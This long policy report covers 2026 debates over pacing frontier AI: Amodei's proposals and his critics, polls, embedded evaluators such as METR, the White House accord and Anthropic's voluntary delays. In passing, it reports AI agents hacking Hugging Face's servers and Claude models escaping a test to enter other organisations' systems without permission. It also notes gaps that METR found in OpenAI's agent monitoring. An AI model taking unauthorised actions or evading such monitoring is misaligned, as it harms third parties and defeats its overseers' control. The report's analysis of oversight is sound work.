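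In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi used three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants to test whether talk of extinction distracts people. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may spend it on whichever danger the industry brings to them.

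Gebru's account of what the companies want fits some of them better than others. Huang and Benioff favour self-regulation, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were planning a standards body without federal oversight. But in June Amodei asked for binding tests that would let a government block his own models. He has also addressed autonomous weapons. In February he refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

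"Faulty, unreliable systems" is also a fair description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face to get information that could not have raised their scores. A system can be both unreliable and powerful, and monitoring it properly would reduce the harms that worry Gebru as well as those that worry Amodei.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects to letting Amodei or his industry set the pace of AI. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause supports that prediction. Karpf also writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

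Karpf wants the government to write and enforce the rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. He also doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent. He expects that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs there, and he thinks the money to match those salaries would probably come from people with a large stake in Anthropic.

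Amodei could fairly answer that he wants governments to make evaluators compulsory and has written that society "must have a say". He also replied to the charge of regulatory capture in August. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", and that the effect of regulation depends on its content.

Karpf's principle also has a practical problem. In September the elected president was calling the alarm a hoax, so leaving the decision to the government would have meant going faster, whatever most voters wanted.

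### The charge of racing while warning

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has organised two well-known statements about AI risk. Amodei signed the first, a 2023 call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second was aimed at his company, Anthropic. The centre announced it on 18 November 2026, just before the company's share sale, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

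*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signers say that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff but has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal.

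The signers want very different things. Nate Soares thinks companies should stop building superintelligence altogether. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, leads a movement to accelerate AI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, among the signers. The statement is therefore strong evidence that people distrust Anthropic for many reasons, but it is no evidence that they agree on how fast AI should develop. Some signers also run AI companies, and Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, has advised Musk's xAI.

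"Quietly" is the weakest word in the statement, because Anthropic announced the February change in a public post and explained its reasons, although it drew much less attention to the escape clause it had widened in 2024. The charge that Anthropic "races" is stronger, because the company was using Claude to help build Claude's successors on a scale few companies could match, even if it later delayed one training run.

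Anthropic usually defends itself by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better to have a careful company at the frontier, where it can study the strongest models and influence the rules. But every developer that considers itself more careful than the others can use the same argument, and each one that joins adds to the pressure on the rest. OpenAI's chief scientist had reasoned similarly about recursive self-improvement. Whether Anthropic has made the race safer overall depends on how much its research and example have improved other companies' safety, which nobody has measured.

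### What Anthropic, Nvidia and Salesforce stood to gain

Chakravorti (2026) reports in *The short seller's argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants* that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale by early June. Private investors then valued it at $965 billion, NDTV reported. By the time Amodei spoke at Dreamforce, Karpf writes, the company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's output.

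The sale on 19 November was the largest ever. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of itself, so most of its owners still had reason to want a high share price afterwards. The valuation was about 34 times Anthropic's annualized revenue of $44 billion in May. Revenue had probably risen by November, but investors were clearly paying for future growth.

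Salesforce had a commercial interest in both guests' companies. It was selling Claudeforce with Anthropic and Koa with Nvidia, and its venture capital arm had owned shares in Anthropic since 2023. Benioff interviewed Amodei two months before the public could buy Anthropic shares.

Nvidia depends heavily on AI. In the financial year to January 2026, about $194 billion of its roughly $216 billion in revenue, or 90 percent, came from data centres. Large cloud companies accounted for roughly half of the data centre revenue. They buy chips partly for their own use and partly to rent to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

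Nvidia also invests in its customers, so it stood to profit from the success of Amodei's company even as Huang contradicted him. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which in turn promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia bought its full stake at the valuation of about $350 billion the press reported at the time, the stake would have been worth a little over $40 billion at Anthropic's listing price, before allowing for shares issued in between. Early in 2026 Nvidia also agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI.

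### How far an interest discredits a claim

An interest is a reason to check what someone says, but it can't make the claim false. A warning is informative only to the extent that the speaker would have kept quiet if there were no danger. If *a* is the chance that someone warns when the danger is real, and *b* the chance that they warn when it is not, then

odds after the warning = odds before × *a* / *b*

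Suppose you think a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real. A disinterested expert would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not, so the expert's warning should raise your estimate to 69 percent. An executive who profits from warnings might also warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, but 60 percent of the time if it were not. The executive's warning should raise your estimate only to 27 percent. If the executive would warn either way, your estimate should stay at 20 percent rather than fall.

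Likewise, if Huang would call AI safe whatever the evidence, his reassurance is no reason to lower an estimate of the risk. Evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either man is more useful, such as the investigation by METR and Redwood Research into what the agents did at Hugging Face.

### Whom a slowdown would help

Burry's claim that slowing down benefits the leading companies is correct if everyone slows down equally. Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead of a follower. The table shows what happens if one or both halve their pace.

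| Who slows down | When the follower reaches the leader's present level | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | After 6 months | It stays at 6 months |
| Both | After 12 months | It grows to 12 months |
| Only the leader | After 6 months | It disappears after 12 months |

A speed limit for the whole industry would therefore extend Anthropic's lead over weaker American rivals. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would reduce it, as would any agreement that left out Chinese developers. Amodei is right that the effect depends on the details, most of which he had left open in September. Compulsory evaluators would probably favour Anthropic slightly, because it had already decided to pay for them and some competitors had not.

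Even a longer lead might not make up for the cost of the delay. At a discount rate of 10 percent, putting off all of a company's future profits by a year lowers their present value by about 9 percent. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is about $136 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its share sale. The company would break even only if the slowdown raised its eventual profits by 10 percent, for example by increasing its market share from 30 to 33 percent. This estimate overstates the cost, since Anthropic could keep selling its current models in the meantime.

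Government limits have already cost Anthropic sales. According to Stocktwits, the company took Mythos and Fable 5 offline after regulators moved to restrict foreign customers' access to them. The lost sales are some evidence against the claim that Amodei wants regulation only to hold back competitors.

The link between Huang's position and Nvidia's income is more direct. If half of Nvidia's data centre revenue came from chips for training, and developers bought half as many of those chips, Nvidia would lose about $48 billion a year. The true loss might be smaller, because customers also need chips to run existing models, and Amodei expects use of those models to grow for years. Nvidia's long-term interest is less clear, because a serious accident could lead governments to impose much harsher limits than Amodei proposed. "Run as fast as you can" is therefore good for Nvidia only if Huang is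 also right that engineers can keep AI safe at that speed.

### What Americans told pollsters

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats chose "too fast". The public's view on the speed of AI development was much closer to Amodei's than to Huang's or Trump's.

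In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China, asked just over 3,000 adults about a trade-off between rules and speed. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent wanted to develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. The majority was no smaller than when people were asked about speed alone, though losing a medical treatment might have seemed worse to them than slower development.

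LeCun blames executives like Amodei and Altman for frightening people. The timing of the rise in public concern only partly fits his explanation. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Executives began to warn of extinction during those months, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time. The share was 50 percent in Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, so concern was already widespread a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

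People who say AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, their children or a nearby data centre. Gebru could count many of them as supporters as easily as Amodei could. Slower AI training would do little for those who mainly object to higher electricity bills.

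## Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord, September to December

Anthropic started on the first step of Amodei's plan three days after Dreamforce. On 18 September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

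Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings, and that there was no settled way to pay for the work.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic itself is paying Accenture, although it said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025 they set up a joint group to sell Claude to large companies and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it.

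American rules bar financial auditors from having close business relationships with the companies they audit. The energy company Enron shows why this independence matters. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. No comparable rule protects Accenture's independence at Anthropic, though it may well do honest work there.

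Government funding would bring its own problems. The US government already has a testing body in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. President Trump had called the warnings about AI a hoax, so evaluators who answered to the White House might hesitate to publish alarming results.

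### METR's team at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, comes closer to what Amodei proposed. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic supplied the team's six members with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

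Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators needed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

News reports differed on how freely METR could publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasised that it could require redactions. Both are right, because METR decides what it concludes but Anthropic can remove confidential supporting evidence.

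METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first large result. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

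Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing a report that competitors could use to go faster would defeat the purpose of pacing. But readers cannot check how METR reached its estimate. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, for example, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. The withheld evidence might help readers choose between those figures, although METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

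METR also disagreed with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company might prefer to leave such a statement out of its own report, but Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it.

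METR's project was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about 15 employees. METR was not paid, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Lorica adds that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models had limits. The project began a month before Amodei's essay, so some of this access was not a result of his new promise.

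Evaluators could tell one company whether another had kept a promise to slow down, even if they can publish their conclusions but not all their evidence. A promise not to start a training run before January would be easy to check.

A promise to halve the pace of progress would be much harder to check. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace at Anthropic was nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The higher figure is more than twice the lower, so a company could halve its pace and an evaluator might still not be sure that anything had changed.

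### The dismissals at OpenAI

Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI had promised similar evaluators. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October, METR reported gaps in how the company watched its own agents, and OpenAI widened its monitoring.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

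The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company complained about how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that shares secrets with an outside evaluator needs rules about who may share what, and a researcher could break those rules while sincerely trying to help the evaluator. An outsider would have to see the messages and the rules to judge whether dismissal was justified. Even if it was, OpenAI's decision could make other employees more cautious, because those who do not know exactly what the three did cannot be sure how to avoid being dismissed themselves.

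Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Suppose five people know about a problem, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 83 percent chance of hearing about it. If caution lowers each person's chance to 5 percent, the evaluator's chance falls to 23 percent, even with the same badge and laptop access.

The law gives these employees limited protection. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, forbids developers to punish certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to deal with it. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Companies could protect these employees by stating in their contracts with evaluators that employees may answer any question an evaluator asks, and that the evaluator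 must protect confidential information. As of October, employees who dealt with outside evaluators had to judge how much to tell them and could lose their jobs if they judged wrongly.

### The promises in the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September was the closest most other large developers came to Amodei's first step. Huang and Amodei both signed it, two weeks after they disagreed at Dreamforce. The other signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The accord's formal name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and "super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. Some accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

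The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four promises. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
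- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company fixes the faults

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. Because the promises cover training, they would apply to an internal prototype like the one responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. The wording about hacking followed several such incidents, including four that Anthropic had reported, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

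None of the promises limits the speed of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could keep all four promises and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed. It would have to fix the faults its auditor found, which might take time, but it did not promise to stop training in the meantime.

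The accord therefore made a start on the common safety standards in Amodei's second step, but not on the limits to the rate of progress. In his November essay, Amodei said the accord had encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. But an auditor who visits twice a year and reports only to the board would satisfy the accord, and would see much less of a company than METR's team sees at Anthropic.

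### A "morally binding" agreement

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a means of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might have some power over an AI company that publicly broke its word.

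The four promises resemble the rules for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Managers at American public companies must assess their own financial controls, outside auditors check those controls at the larger companies, and an independent board committee oversees the auditors. But the accord is not a law and has no penalties, whereas under Sarbanes-Oxley a public body inspects the auditors and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

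Companies' record on earlier promises suggests how much they do without penalties. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including Nvidia, made voluntary commitments on AI safety to President Biden's White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but a promise is of little use to competitors or the public if they can't see whether the company is keeping it.

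Opinions of the accord depended largely on what people thought should come next. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a move towards self-regulation but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg called it "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm.

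Courts may impose some of the missing penalties. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under a California computer crime law. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they win, companies will have a financial reason to keep the promise about hacking.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates. The White House gave the job of following it up to a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the companies. The six were the same as in September, with xAI now listed under its parent company, SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the full list:

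| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check that the company is complying |

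The dates make the accord easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But they only set when the work begins, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing it. The company also agreed only to "aim" for a board meeting. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the new dates did not change that.

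A slow audit could fall behind the models it covers. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until late 2025. At that rate, they would improve about as much during a six-month audit as they once did in a year, and the auditor might describe a model that the company had already replaced. This is less of a problem for embedded evaluators, who stay at the company and can examine the next model while it is in training.

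Anthropic has little to do to meet the deadlines because it already had three outside evaluators. The deadlines are harder for a company that had none, since four weeks is a short time to find an auditor with the right expertise. METR, for example, is small and already had a team at Anthropic. If the six companies compete for the same few specialists, some may settle for a general auditing firm with less expertise in neural networks.

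### Huang's signature

Huang had said at Dreamforce that AI needed no new laws or regulations. The accord is neither a law nor a regulation, so he did not contradict himself by signing it. At the White House he repeated his view that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", and nothing he signed obliged Nvidia or its customers to slow down. Companies keep running and take responsibility for their own safety, which is close to what he had recommended.

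The accord fits less well with Huang's reasons. At Dreamforce he had argued that market forces already make companies careful. If those forces were enough, the six companies would not have needed to promise one another and the president that they would hire auditors. Huang had also left each company to decide whether it felt out of control. Under the accord, an outside auditor and a board committee would have a say in that decision, which answers one of the main objections to his position.

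The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Huang may think that time will never come, but the text he signed is softer than his statement two weeks earlier that "We don't need any new laws". In December Nvidia signed another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that these ten principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. Huang seems willing to make promises about safety as long as they stay voluntary.

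The accord's signers promised to monitor their models during use as well as training. Monitoring use will be hard for Nvidia, because it publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and cannot watch what people do with copies on their own computers. An auditor could examine those models before Nvidia publishes them, but after that the controls depend on whoever downloads the files.

### The United States and China

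Amodei's third step was an understanding with authoritarian states, above all China. In September Trump hosted Xi Jinping, China's leader, on a state visit. The United States then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei applauded the "incident reporting hotline" in a footnote to his November essay and linked to a White House fact sheet about the visit. The fact sheet is one government's summary, so it is weaker evidence of what China accepted than a text signed by both governments.

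A working hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding by letting officials in Beijing ask American officials about an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its servers four days before OpenAI's staff connected it to their own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have spent those four days treating an accident as an American attack.

The Cold War offers a precedent. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental nuclear detonation, and eight months later they signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles. But they had been negotiating those limits since 1969, and neither the United States nor China has announced talks on limiting the pace of AI. A channel also works only if both sides answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after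 American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The two statements are compatible, but neither commits either country to a specific measure.

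The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its published summary of their meeting. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but without a text nobody can say how much involvement it requires. A soldier who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in each decision, but perhaps only slightly.

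None of these contacts deals with the speed of development or with how either country would check on the other. China and the rest of the G20, a group of large economies, did endorse the American-backed Carolina Principles on AI before the group's December summit. But the principles are non-binding, and they encourage governments to regulate lightly and avoid creating new regulatory agencies. An agreement to pace AI across borders would probably need such an agency in each country, with inspectors who could find out what its developers were training.

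## Amodei's November essay and whether Anthropic has slowed down

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In September he had asked for limits on the rate of progress but did not propose a rule to set them. In the new essay he gave "an early outline" of a federal law with five principles, and listed steps that Anthropic had taken without such a law. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

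### The five principles

The first principle is risk assessment. Anthropic had long supported rules requiring companies to assess the models they sell. Amodei now wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. An assessment takes staff time, but a company can continue at full speed once it has finished one.

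The second is testing and auditing, by government agencies or by private organisations that the government licenses. The government could stop a company from training, selling or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This goes well beyond what Amodei asked for in June, which was only the power to block or reverse a release. He wants a fixed administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing these risks is so weak.

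The third would turn Anthropic's promise about embedded evaluators into a legal duty for every frontier company.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He would make companies wait before they use a new model to improve the next one. He would still let them use models for mundane work such as writing code to filter data, which he says they have done for years.

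The fifth is pacing itself, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two ways it could work. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could stop them from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei is open to both but prefers the thresholds because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggested that Congress could let the Commerce Department's testing centre decide when a company has to stop.

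Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. Inspectors can count chips, whereas a threshold rule requires someone to judge whether safety has improved enough. Limiting research computing would also slow the search for better training methods, while limiting only the size of training runs would not. But under a limit on computing power, a company could not earn the right to go faster by making its models safer.

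### How the waiting period would work

Under the proposed law, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime, so a wait of *w* days would delay progress by less than *w* days. If the old model makes research *s*₁ times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it *s*₂ times as fast, the delay is

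*w* × (1 − *s*₁/*s*₂)

Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one triples it. In a 14-day wait, the company does research that would take 28 days without a model, instead of 42. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 14 days' worth in about five days.

Lifland's group used a more detailed model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay two milestones. The table compares the group's median estimates with the simple example, continued for six AI models that each make research 50% faster than the one before did.

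| Waiting period | Simple example, six models | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 4 to 6 months | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland warns that his numbers are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he also assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which he calls generous. A rule that covered only large jumps in capability would probably cause less delay.

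Amodei's definition doesn't specify what "significantly greater" means. If the threshold is high, a company could avoid the wait by making five small upgrades instead of one large one. The definition also leaves unclear when the waiting period should begin, because companies keep training a model after they first test it and can use an unfinished version. Nor does it settle how to classify research that helps both safety and capabilities. In its July figures, Anthropic counted work as capabilities research if it helped both equally, and a law could use the same rule.

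Parekh reports that Amodei credited OpenAI with a possible measure of capability called perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions give a lower score. Developers can measure it precisely and with little compute. But perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, and a model can become a much better agent in post-training without predicting text any better.

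Enforcement would depend on people inside the companies. Anthropic already screens its agents' actions on its main internal platform, so it could probably keep a new model away from capabilities research for a set time. Embedded evaluators could inspect the records. The government would also need a penalty large enough to outweigh the head start a company could gain by cheating.

### What Anthropic did without a law

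Anthropic's voluntary steps affect different things, and only some of them affect the speed of development.

| Step | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| A 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier can help improve future models | Speed |
| Pretraining of the next model moved from November to January or later | Speed |
| Full internal use of one frontier model delayed | Speed, while the limits last |
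| Dozens of technical staff moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others moving | Speed and safety work |
| General release of new frontier models paused | Release dates |
| Restricted computing clusters, and more than 18,000 internal security issues fixed | Security |
| METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company | Disclosure |

Some reports confused Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining with its pause on releases. Johnson described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, gives the same impression. The pause on releases has no end date and will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so either the pause began later or it did not cover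 that model.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two figures measure different things. Anthropic may well lose six weeks to a competitor that starts its own run on time, but the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

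In September the analyst Gil Luria said that six months without pretraining would convince him the companies were serious. Anthropic has offered about a quarter of that. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much. But one morning's price is weak evidence, and weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking may also have raised it.

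The staff moves may matter more than the delay. If the 533 signers of the July statement made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, as estimated, the company has a staff of roughly 5,000, and 100 people are only about 2 percent of it. But they come from the much smaller group that makes the models more capable, and they include several of that group's most senior leaders. Nolan reports that the first few dozen moved indefinitely, while Parekh writes that Amodei described the voluntary steps in general as experiments.

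The 14-day wait drew the angriest response. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before it could no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by at most 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. He also objected that Amodei wanted a longer wait but would not adopt one without a guarantee that competitors would do the same. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

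The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei said the wait might get longer. Even a short wait has some practical value, because Anthropic will learn how to keep a new model out of capabilities research before a law requires it.

### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer also known as thezvi, supports much of the proposed law but disputes the thinking behind Anthropic's strategy.

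Mowshowitz first objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". He calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment, the idea that good practice and moderate caution will be enough. He accepts that careless companies make the risks worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The Hugging Face attack fits that view, since OpenAI had safeguards it failed to use. But nobody has tested whether the same practices would control a model far more capable than its supervisors. Amodei replies in part that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against bad AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That promise would do little good unless Anthropic reached that conclusion in time.

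Mowshowitz also attacks the "Race to the Top", Amodei's name for the idea that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices if those practices win it staff and customers. He argues that to lead that race, Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, which pushes its competitors to do both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade-off. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but thinks a leader has more influence. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, which Mowshowitz treats as a reason for Anthropic not to lead.

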